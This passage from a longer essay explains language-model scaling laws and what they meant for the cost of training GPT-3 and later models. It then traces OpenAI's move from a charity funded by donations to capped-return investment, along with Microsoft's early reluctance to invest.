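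The error on these plots is called the loss. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over a long text the model has not seen. A loss of 2.00 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because no model can predict text perfectly.

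### Baidu's learning curves

Researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu made the first broad set of such measurements. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech, using about 50 years of GPU time in all. For word-predicting models they took a standard collection of a billion words, trained on portions from 0.1% to 40% of it, and searched each time for the model size that did best. The results followed a power law:

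error = a × m^b

Here m is the amount of training text, a is a constant, and b was about −0.066. Ten times as much text therefore lowers the error by 14%. Halving the error takes about 39,000 times as much text, so progress was dependable but very expensive.

Two quite different network designs gave almost the same scaling exponent. Better designs lowered the whole line without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues called scaling a "lower-risk complement" to the search for new designs, which depended on "unreliable epiphany". They suggested using the curves to estimate how much computing power a given accuracy would require.

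Baidu published reasoning close to that behind GPT-3 two and a half years before GPT-3 appeared, but it did not release a model of that size, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, until December 2021. Knowing about a scaling law was evidently not enough to make a rich company act on it. Baidu's curves left room for doubt because they came from older designs than the transformer, which every GPT model uses, and because the largest language models deviated from the trend until the researchers retuned them.

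### OpenAI's formula

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for transformers at OpenAI. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Making a model deeper or wider at the same total size changed the loss by only a few percent. Size, data and compute mattered far more, and each had its own power law. The most useful one for somebody buying computing was:

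L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

L is the loss, C is the compute when spent as efficiently as possible, and C₀ is a fitted constant. Increasing the compute tenfold lowers the loss by about 11%. The researchers saw no sign of deviation from this trend within the range they tested.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gave a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is theTOTAL compute, so ten times the compute called for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. Brown and colleagues cite this analysis as their reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. For GPT-3's compute, the rule gives a model of roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on how one adjusts for the number of tokens processed at a time, so GPT-3's actual size of 175 billion was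 on the cautious side by OpenAI's own formula.

Kaplan and colleagues still expected their forecast to fail at some scale. They calculated that their laws for compute and data would contradict each other at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64E19 FLOP), so the laws had to fail at or before that point. The estimate was uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, well inside the range where its own developers thought the forecast might fail.

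### What OpenAI knew before it paid

Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling paper in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, but they had the results earlier. They write in a footnote that a similar study by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, which dates from September 2019, appeared after they had completed their own work. All ten also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, so the GPT-3 team had easy access to the results.

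The date OpenAI decided to train GPT-3 is not public. Cottier estimates that the project took 92 days. Counting back from the GPT-3 paper in late May 2020 suggests that it began in the winter of 2019–20, unless OpenAI held the finished model for a long time. If it began then, OpenAI had the scaling-law formula before it committed the computing power.

Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment in July 2019, before the scaling law was published. OpenAI's experiments may already have been under way, since their training text includes links from as late as October 2018, and Microsoft could have seen early curves. The published law can explain why OpenAI was willing to put so much of the capital into a single model, but not why the capital was available.

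The forecast was also a long extrapolation. At the scaling paper's standard training length, its largest model used about 1/270 of GPT-3's compute. Well-informed people expected the trend to weaken. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, quoted in the GPT-3 paper, noted that a recent doubling in model size had brought a 1.5% gain on a test of predicting a passage's last word, and concluded that more hardware and data were not the way forward. GPT-3 then raised the best score on that test from 68% to 76%, and to 86% when the prompt included worked examples. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen admits having thought, despite the scaling papers, that further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues found at most a slight departure from the predicted trend.

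### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI made a stricter test with GPT-4. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes, the developers fitted the curve

L = a × C^b + c

to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. They made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any of its results, and the final loss matched it closely. If GPT-4's final run cost the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimate, and cost rises in proportion to compute, none of the small models cost more than about $4,000.

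The team also forecast GPT-4's programming ability, measured by how often the model would solve problems from a test called HumanEval. It based the predictions on models with at most a thousandth of the compute and recorded them before GPT-4's training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

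This forecast is much better evidence than GPT-3 that a laboratory can predict how a large run will turn out. It is weaker evidence about the decision to fund a run, because the run had already started. At that stage, a forecast is mainly useful for detecting problems, since a loss that departs from the predicted curve is a sign that something has gone wrong.

### The same loss for less compute

A scaling law forecasts what a particular recipe will yield. It cannot show that another recipe would have been cheaper, and OpenAI's was not the cheapest. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, most of them larger than those in the OpenAI study, and fitted this formula:

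L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, the second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little text. The constants in the paper are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For GPT-3, the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00

Training on too little text caused four-fifths of the avoidable loss. Cottier's cheaper 15-billion-parameter equivalent has penalties of 0.14 and 0.17, which add up to the same avoidable loss.

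Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of OpenAI's mistake to its training schedule. Developers gradually reduce the size of the adjustments to a model's parameters during a run, and the schedule for this should match the run's length. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule throughout and measured losses partway through, which made training on less text look worse than it was. DeepMind confirmed its own rule by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute budget as the much larger Gopher. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

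The formula's constants later needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the formula again. They found that the printed constants did not fit the data well, partly because of rounding and partly because DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, which the original researchers confirmed. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, and they change the calculation for GPT-3 a good deal:

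| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, original constants | 175 billion | 0.30 trillion | 3.15E23 | 2.00 |
| Cheapest match, original constants | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 1.05E23 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3, corrected constants | 175 billion | 0.30 trillion | 3.15E23 | 2.01 |
| Cheapest match, corrected constants | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 1.9E23 | 2.01 |

The corrected formula reduces the possible saving from two-thirds to about two-fifths. On Cottier's central estimate of $12 million for the final run, OpenAI overspent by nearly $5 million rather than $8 million. The cost of matching GPT-3 in 2022, which Cottier put at $300,000, rises to a little over $500,000. The main finding still holds, because the corrected formula agrees with DeepMind's two other methods. Those had already pointed to about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two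 for GPT-3.

Some of the early money went on parameters that did little good, but OpenAI could not simply have spent it on training with more text instead. It had assembled about 500 billion tokens, and even the corrected recipe needs about 50% more. The excess parameters also made the model more expensive to run for as long as it was in use, since a 41-billion-parameter model would have cost about a quarter as much. Developers now often train on well over 20 tokens per parameter for this reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the 20-token ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of use.

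### From loss to revenue

Some of the people who developed these laws, including Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, have argued that they reduce commercial risk too. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which they co-wrote, argues that scaling laws "de-risk" investment because a developer can put in a known sum for a fairly predictable return, and that this may help justify the spending inside large institutions. A manager who fears being blamed for a failure would certainly rather support a proposal with a scaling curve than with intuition. The paper was written at Anthropic, a young company that would need a great deal of capital for large models.

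But their argument requires something of economic value to improve smoothly as the loss falls, and one of their own examples shows that this can fail badly. GPT-3-type models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion, even though the loss fell smoothly throughout. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) compares paying for a larger model to "buying a mystery box", because the developer can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but doesn't know which ones.

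Test performance is hard to predict from scale partly because of how tests are scored. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces this difficulty, for multiple-choice tests, to the probability that a model assigns to the wrong answers. The loss depends only on the probability assigned to the text that actually follows. Whether the model picks the right option also depends on how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong options, which is harder to forecast.

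Even a perfect forecast of a model's abilities would leave out how many people will want them, what those people will pay, and what rivals will be selling by then.

### Large runs that disappointed

Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but its developers trained it on only 270 billion tokens. Training took about 8.6E23 FLOP, or 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. DeepMind's original formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for it, hardly better than GPT-3's 2.00, and 1.94 for Chinchilla, which used about a third less compute than Megatron-Turing NLG. The three models learned from different texts, so these figures compare the models' sizes and token counts rather than measured results, but Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG across a wide range of tests. The companies did not publish the cost. At the list price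 in Cottier's A100 example, with chips running at 30% to 50% of full speed, the final run would have cost about $4.5 million to $7.5 million. A power law held, but the companies still got poor value because they had followed the wrong rule for dividing compute between parameters and training tokens.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, also disappointed, but because a competitor had found a cheaper way to make a model useful. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that many people found GPT-4.5 underwhelming. It quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI itself judged the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final training runs for 2024 cost about $480 million in total. GPT-4.5's run was the largest, so it probably cost a few hundred million dollars.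 Nothing public suggests that the model's training loss was worse than forecast, but scaling laws don't measure the commercial risk that a competitor will find a cheaper method.

xAI's $490 million Grok 4 had a similar reception. According to Transformer, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI had spent too little on improving its methods before the large run.

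### Paying for information in stages

These failures cost less than they might have because laboratories usually train smaller models first and use each run to judge whether the next is worth paying for. If every run uses ten times the compute of the one before, all the earlier runs together cost about a ninth as much as the current one. A laboratory that plans a $50 million model but gives up after a disappointing $5 million run has lost about $5.6 million, including the smaller runs before it.

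How much this is worth depends on where the risk lies. The earlier example was a $50 million bet with a 10% chance of $1 billion. That 10% is the chance that the model works multiplied by the chance that a working model sells. Suppose that $1 million of small runs would show for certain whether the model will work. All these figures are invented.

| Chance it works | Chance it then sells | Expected gain without small runs | Expected gain with small runs | Chance of losing the $50 million with small runs |
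|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | $50 million | $89 million | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | $50 million | $74 million | 40% |
| 100% | 10% | $50 million | $49 million | 90% |

Without the small runs, the chance of losing the $50 million is 90% in every row. The small runs are most valuable to a laboratory that doubts the technology but is confident in the market, and have no value to one that is already certain the model will work. Scaling laws should therefore have been most persuasive to sceptics, although sceptics were also the least likely to fund the experiments.

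A laboratory also has to judge each stage by the right measure. GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter version used about 4% of the full model's training compute, and models of about that size could barely add three-digit numbers. A laboratory that required arithmetic ability before continuing would have stopped there. Loss was a better guide, but a laboratory that relied on it had to trust that lower loss would bring useful abilities.

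Scaling up in stages reduces what a laboratory can lose before its next decision, but each stage still puts more money at risk than the last. OpenAI could pay for the first stages with donations. GPT-3 then took about 3,800 times as much compute as GPT-1, and donations were unlikely to grow that fast.

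## OpenAI's move from donations to capped returns

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a charity, and its founders announced far more money than donors ever gave it. Two of them, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk, another founder, proposed announcing $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI wrote in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) that the charity received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk put his contribution at $38 million in court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

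Nearly all the public evidence on how OpenAI raised money comes from people who later faced each other in court. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned the charity's mission. OpenAI responded by publishing old emails, the lawsuit brought out more, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets in chronological order. Each side quoted selectively. Musk's lawyers cited a 2017 call in which Musk wanted OpenAI to be an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI then published the notes of the call in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which show that Musk added in the same sentence that it would be a "B-corp or C-corp", both of which are for-profit. Still, the emails predate the dispute and GPT-3, so they are better evidence than the same people's sworn testimony in 2026.

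### Why OpenAI wanted more chips

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told Musk that AI still lacked key ideas, that these came from top people, and that large clusters of chips played "a less important role". By June 2017 he thought almost the opposite. OpenAI published the later emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024).

Sutskever reasoned that a laboratory can use its chips either to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly. Until recently, a large cluster had helped only with the first, because nobody could get many GPUs to work together on a single experiment, so a university group could compete with Google. Now engineers could combine hundreds of GPUs with hundreds of ordinary processors and run an experiment 100 times larger than one machine could manage in about the same time. He attributed 95% of progress to big, fast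 experiments and concluded that the smallest competitive cluster had grown 10 to 100 times larger.

Language models had little to do with this. Sutskever's example was Dota 2, a five-on-five video game that OpenAI's program learned by playing against itself. Experiments on the simple one-on-one version already took more than 1,000 processor cores, and the full game would need experiments at least ten times larger.

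In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a plan to expand OpenAI from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million in equipment and $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. The equipment budget works out at about $2,700 for each added GPU, roughly a ninth of what a V100 cost with its share of the server and network, so Sutskever was probably pricing consumer graphics cards. Even so, the plan would have cost more than half of what OpenAI spent in 2017, and OpenAI would still have had only a twentieth of the 100,000 GPUs that Sutskever thought Google's main AI group had.

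OpenAI's long-term goal was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Sutskever saw reason to believe that OpenAI could build it with less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI was on course to spend more than that on research computing in 2024 and 2025 alone. Sutskever also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, which did not happen.

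GPT-3 alone doesn't show whether OpenAI acted from great confidence or because it had little to lose. These emails suggest that Sutskever, at least, was confident. They also indicate that OpenAI's researchers became convinced that bigger experiments were the way forward before they went looking for the money. Sutskever called funding "the biggest piece that's outside of our direct control".

### More donations

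Musk was giving OpenAI $5 million a quarter in 2017, which would have covered about two-thirds of that year's spending. He stopped paying when talks about a new company broke down that September. Altman testified that this left OpenAI very little time before its cash ran out, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs in the meantime. This was financing risk in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's sense, because the project was going well. That August, OpenAI's program had beaten the world's best players at one-against-one Dota.

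The remaining founders disagreed about how much donors would give. Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, reported their views that September. Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. A large gift might also come from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Karnofsky disliked the idea of a for-profit OpenAI and might have given more if it stayed a charity. Altman guessed $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment.

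In private notes from November 2017, Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million in 2018 and wrote that, for the moment, more dollars "wouldn't make us move faster". The notes also record Musk's pessimism about fundraising. By his account, he had tried hard to win over Bill Gates, who never even visited the office, and he had expected to be one donor among several but had ended up giving 70% of the cash. He thought people would "run to the hills" once they saw the $10 billion that OpenAI eventually wanted.

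OpenAI decided to try raising donations anyway, and by its account Musk congratulated it on a successful round in January 2018. Donors were still giving, but OpenAI's founders were planning for a sum about a hundred times larger than anything donors had given.

### A company under Musk

The founders, including Musk, agreed in the summer of 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. Brockman's timetable called for the charity to continue until the end of that year, followed by a company for research and hardware from 2018 and a government project at an unknown date. Brockman and Sutskever wanted to start with much more than $100 million because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much.

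Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares, the post of chief executive and the right to appoint four directors, while the other founders together would appoint three. He told them that this initial control would "change quickly" as new investors joined the board, and he registered a company for this arrangement on 15 September. Five days later, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the arrangement gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over.

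Altman testified in 2026 that one exchange had been especially alarming. The other founders had asked what would happen to Musk's control after he died, and Musk had suggested passing it on to his children, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. Musk says the others went back on an agreement because they wanted as many of the shares as possible for themselves. Either way, the plan failed over who would control the company, before anyone had asked outside investors for the money.

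### A merger with Tesla

Musk then proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, his car company. OpenAI recalls an offer of an immediate $1 billion budget that would grow exponentially. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, made the case for the move in a January 2018 email. He thought that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could never fund itself on Google's scale. DeepMind's operating expenses, excluding compute, had been about $250 million in 2016, still a small sum for a parent company earning around $20 billion a year. Karpathy therefore suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow", help it build self-driving cars, and fund itself from the profits.

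Musk endorsed joining Tesla as the only path with any hope against Google, but OpenAI's team did not want to work there. Sutskever worried about being locked in. In notes from the previous November, Brockman ranked a for-profit company with suitable control first, then a well-funded charity, then quitting to start something new. He preferred even the existing charity to Tesla. OpenAI's leaders turned down a very large budget because of its conditions, which counts against the view that OpenAI took whatever capital it could get. Musk left the board in February 2018.

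Karpathy's email also contains an argument that helps OpenAI's critics. He wrote that a for-profit OpenAI with its existing team would "likely bring in a lot of investment". He objected that building a product would distract from research and that investors might push in the wrong direction.

### A sale of tokens

For a few weeks in the winter of 2017–18, OpenAI planned to raise $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Zilis later described the idea as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so buyers would presumably have received a claim on future computing. According to OpenAI, Musk at first supported the sale and told the others that they had solved the long-term funding problem. By 21 January, Altman was reporting many concerns among OpenAI's safety researchers. Ten days later, Musk refused to support the sale, predicting "a massive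 loss of credibility", and Brockman replied that the others had been moving towards the same view.

A public sale would have spread the risk among thousands of buyers, few of whom could judge the research. OpenAI dropped the idea before finding out whether they would buy. In March 2018, Zilis reported that Altman was instead working on an investment with returns capped at 50 times the amount invested, and that four or five large companies seemed willing to buy it just for access to OpenAI's work.

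### What investors agreed to in 2019

OpenAI announced the new structure a year later, in *OpenAI LP* (2019). OpenAI LP was a partnership that took investors' money and employed most of the staff of about 100. The original charity, now called OpenAI Nonprofit, controlled it through its board. Investors and employees had to sign an agreement that OpenAI's charter, its published statement of aims, came before their financial interests. Only a minority of the board could hold a stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as whether to pay investors.

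OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and any profit above that would go to the charity. It negotiated the cap with each investor and expected the cap to be lower in later rounds, as the risk fell.

A summary of terms that Altman sent to Musk advised readers to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*. The operating agreement of a later OpenAI subsidiary repeats this advice and adds that it may be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". It also states that the company may never make a profit and has no obligation to.

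Musk testified that he read only the headline of the summary. The Star's *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026) dates the summary to August 2017, but 2018 is much more likely, since the emails do not mention a capped return before March 2018. Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, did read the summary, and told the court that a for-profit company asking for donations had not seemed realistic.

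In March 2019 Altman told Musk that Hoffman and the investor Vinod Khosla had led the first investment round, and that all the investors understood "they should never expect a profit". Hoffman's money came from a charitable foundation, so a loss would have reduced the foundation's other giving rather than Hoffman's own fortune. Khosla's firm, Khosla Ventures, invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. The announcement mentions other investors but does not name them or give the size of the round. Microsoft did not take part in this round but invested $1 billion in July. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps.

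In *OpenAI's original VC bet* (2026), Khosla told the journalist Lily Mae Lazarus that the bet was twice as large as any first investment Khosla had made in 40 years. Khosla also wrote to the firm's backers, apologising for a deal that looked "foolhardy" and saying that it would go ahead anyway. Besides a financial return, Khosla wanted a counterweight to Google and to Chinese AI. This is a successful investor's recollection, and such stories tend to become more flattering over time. But large training runs are a poor fit for venture capital, and the letter suggests that Khosla expected the firm's backers to think so.

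### What a cap does to a bet

For an investor who sees a chance p of getting back M times the stake, and otherwise nothing, the expected return on each dollar is:

expected return = p × (the smaller of M and the cap)

Take a 1% chance of a 1,000-fold return. Without a cap, each dollar is worth 0.01 × 1,000, or $10 on average. With a cap of 100 it is worth 0.01 × 100, or exactly the dollar put in. The other $9 goes to the charity. Here are some other invented odds:

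| Chance of success | Return if it succeeds | Expected return per dollar, no cap | Expected return per dollar, cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000-fold | $10 | $1 |
| 5% | 1,000-fold | $50 | $5 |
| 5% | 100-fold | $5 | $5 |
| 10% | 20-fold | $2 | $2 |

The cap makes no difference to the bet in the last row, $50 million for a 10% chance of $1 billion. An investor who hoped OpenAI would become a good ordinary company therefore gave up nothing by accepting the cap, which was expensive only for those betting on an enormous success.

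Investors also had to believe that OpenAI had some chance of reaching the cap. With returns capped at 100 times the investment, an investor would break even on average only if that chance was at least 1%. Someone who could earn 10% a year elsewhere and expected to wait ten years would need a chance of about 2.6%, or 5.2% at the cap of 50 that Altman first considered. An investor who thought the chance was lower was partly making a donation, as the investment paperwork suggested.

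The cap did not reduce investors' possible losses. In Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), Sutskever compared the arrangement to a bond because OpenAI's obligation to its investors was finite and ended once it had paid them. The comparison helps explain the limit on returns, but a borrower must repay a bond, while OpenAI LP owed its investors nothing if it failed. Investors therefore took a shareholder's risk for a limited reward. In ordinary financial terms, that is a worse offer than plain shares but a better one than a donation, since donors, as Sutskever pointed out, get no money back.

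Khosla's $50 million could return at most $5 billion. At a starting valuation of $1 billion, the stake would reach that limit when OpenAI was worth $100 billion, or somewhat more once new investors had diluted Khosla's share. The limit must have seemed almost theoretical in 2019, but OpenAI has since become worth several times $100 billion.

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional company with no limit on profits, according to the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim. Altman argued in May 2025 that capping profits had made sense when one laboratory seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, accepted a restructuring in October 2025, and OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The charity,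 now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new company and a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026.

OpenAI had expected the cap on returns to fall as its prospects improved, because later investors would be taking less risk, but it removed the cap instead. OpenAI could limit investors' profits while a few sympathetic people could supply the money it needed. Once it needed billions from investors with no particular attachment to its mission, they could insist on the usual terms.

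### Could OpenAI have remained a charity?

Altman argued in court that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The court did not settle whether he was right. Musk had asked for as much as $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury in Oakland deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk had three years to sue over the claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and two years over the claim that the defendants had enriched themselves unjustly, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit After Jury Says He Sued 'Too Late'*. Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to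 Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had abandoned the founding mission.

As his main evidence, Altman testified that he and Brockman had tried to raise enough from charitable donors and got about $50 million, when they needed hundreds of millions and eventually billions. OpenAI counts more than $90 million from donors other than Musk, but Altman was probably describing only what came in after Musk stopped giving. If Musk had given 70% of the cash by November 2017, and less than $45 million in total, everyone else had given under $20 million by then, so more than $70 million must have arrived later. Donations from others therefore rose a good deal after Musk withdrew, but stayed far below the scale of Sutskever's plans.

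Musk made Altman's case more strongly than Altman did. In December 2018 he wrote to the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI often quotes this email, which shows that Musk, who later sued over the change, had not believed donations would be enough. His forecast was wrong, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 within about 18 months on much less than billions a year. Musk was also talking about keeping up with Google in general, and had left OpenAI after failing to bring it into Tesla.

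OpenAI's own correspondence is the best evidence on the other side. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he and Sutskever were talking to had an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments". The difference supports Altman, since investors were keener than donors. But it also suggests that OpenAI could have sold ordinary shares, as does the interest of several large companies two months later. OpenAI's leaders chose the cap to protect the mission, and it may well have put off some investors.

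Altman wrote to Musk in December 2018 that OpenAI had enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth", a period that extends past the release of GPT-3. OpenAI had not yet announced OpenAI LP or received any of Microsoft's investment, but this does not show that it could have built GPT-3 on donations alone. Altman's estimate may already have included some investors' money, because he had hoped in April 2018 to complete the first capped round within weeks. We also don't know whether "aggressive growth" allowed for a model as expensive as GPT-3.

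The weakest argument was a comparison with Stanford University. In cross-examination, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman whether he knew that Stanford had raised $3 billion. But Stanford has generations of wealthy graduates and a long-established fundraising office, and it collects for everything from hospitals to scholarships, whereas OpenAI was three years old and wanted the money for computers. Altman's reply was no better. He said, "I do not believe I could get $200 billion into a nonprofit," referring to the value of the Foundation's stake. That stake grew valuable only later, and the relevant question is how much OpenAI could have raised in 2018 and 2019.

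OpenAI spent roughly $30 million in 2017. At that rate, 2018 through 2020 would have cost $90 million. GPT-3's compute would have added $49 million on Cottier's central estimate, so by this rough calculation OpenAI would have needed about $140 million. The $70 million or so that donors gave after 2017 would have covered half of that. With Karnofsky's possible $100 million, OpenAI would have had about $170 million, enough to cover all of it.

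This calculation is generous. OpenAI's staff nearly doubled between mid-2017 and early 2019, so its costs could not have stayed at $30 million. Some of the $70 million may have arrived after 2020, and donors might have objected to spending a third of the budget on one model. But the calculation suggests that a single large gift, which one foundation had at least hinted at, could have made GPT-3 affordable for a charity. GPT-4 would have been much harder to fund, because its hardware cost about $800 million to buy.

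Altman's claim is therefore stronger for the laboratory OpenAI hoped to become than for the model that made it famous. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, reports that Altman made the claim about the long term in October 2019, but notes that the charity United Way says it raises $4.6 billion every year. A draft of the March 2019 announcement said more bluntly of the past, "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit." OpenAI cut that sentence before publishing and wrote instead that no existing legal structure struck the right balance.

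Altman testified that the first capped round also fell far short of what the company wanted, though it kept OpenAI going. In the March 2019 email that told Musk about the round, Altman mentioned that OpenAI was already discussing another investment of several billion dollars.

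## Why Microsoft invested in OpenAI

Microsoft's talks with OpenAI led to its first investment, $1 billion, in July 2019. Eighteen months earlier, Microsoft's executives had refused OpenAI a discount that would have cost a fraction of that amount. Two lawsuits have since made many of the executives' emails public, which show what they expected well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

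### The discount Microsoft would not renew

OpenAI was first a customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which was trying to catch up with Amazon's. In 2016 Microsoft agreed to supply OpenAI with $60 million of computing over three years for $10 million. OpenAI paid 24 cents an hour for a GPU that Azure listed at $1.15. Altman described the discount to Musk as a donation, but Microsoft saw it more as advertising. A slide deck from August 2016, which the news site GeekWire found in court documents, lists the expected benefits, including a "halo effect" for Azure's new GPUs and winning a prominent customer from Amazon.

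OpenAI used up the computing in half the time. In August 2017 Altman asked for about $300 million more, at list prices, to train a team of five AI Dota players, and said OpenAI could pay for only a little of it. According to Windows Central, Jason Zander, who ran Azure, wrote that such a deal would need to bring in over $500 million of extra revenue. Zander's team put the cost to Microsoft at about $150 million, which Zander called "a non-starter". Altman then offered to share OpenAI's technology with Xbox, Microsoft's games division, in return for sponsorship. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* reports that Xbox was interested, but not enough to cover the $35 million to $50 million in credits OpenAI wanted.

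By January 2018 Microsoft's executives doubted OpenAI's research as well as the price. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, could not tell what OpenAI was working on or how it might help Microsoft. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI" and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no breakthrough coming.

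Their best argument for continuing was the risk of losing OpenAI to Amazon. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) quotes Zander's worst case, in which OpenAI would move to Amazon's cloud and then produce "some big new innovation" that Microsoft's competitor would share. Microsoft still declined, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google's cloud. Microsoft's executives thought little of the research, and fear of a rival was not enough to make them commit even $35 million.

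### What changed by June 2019

Scott explained the change of mind to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, in an email of 12 June 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) reports that the email became public, heavily redacted, through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. Scott had dismissed OpenAI and Google's laboratories while they competed over games, which he now called "a mistake". They had since used their infrastructure to train language models that Microsoft "couldn't easily replicate".

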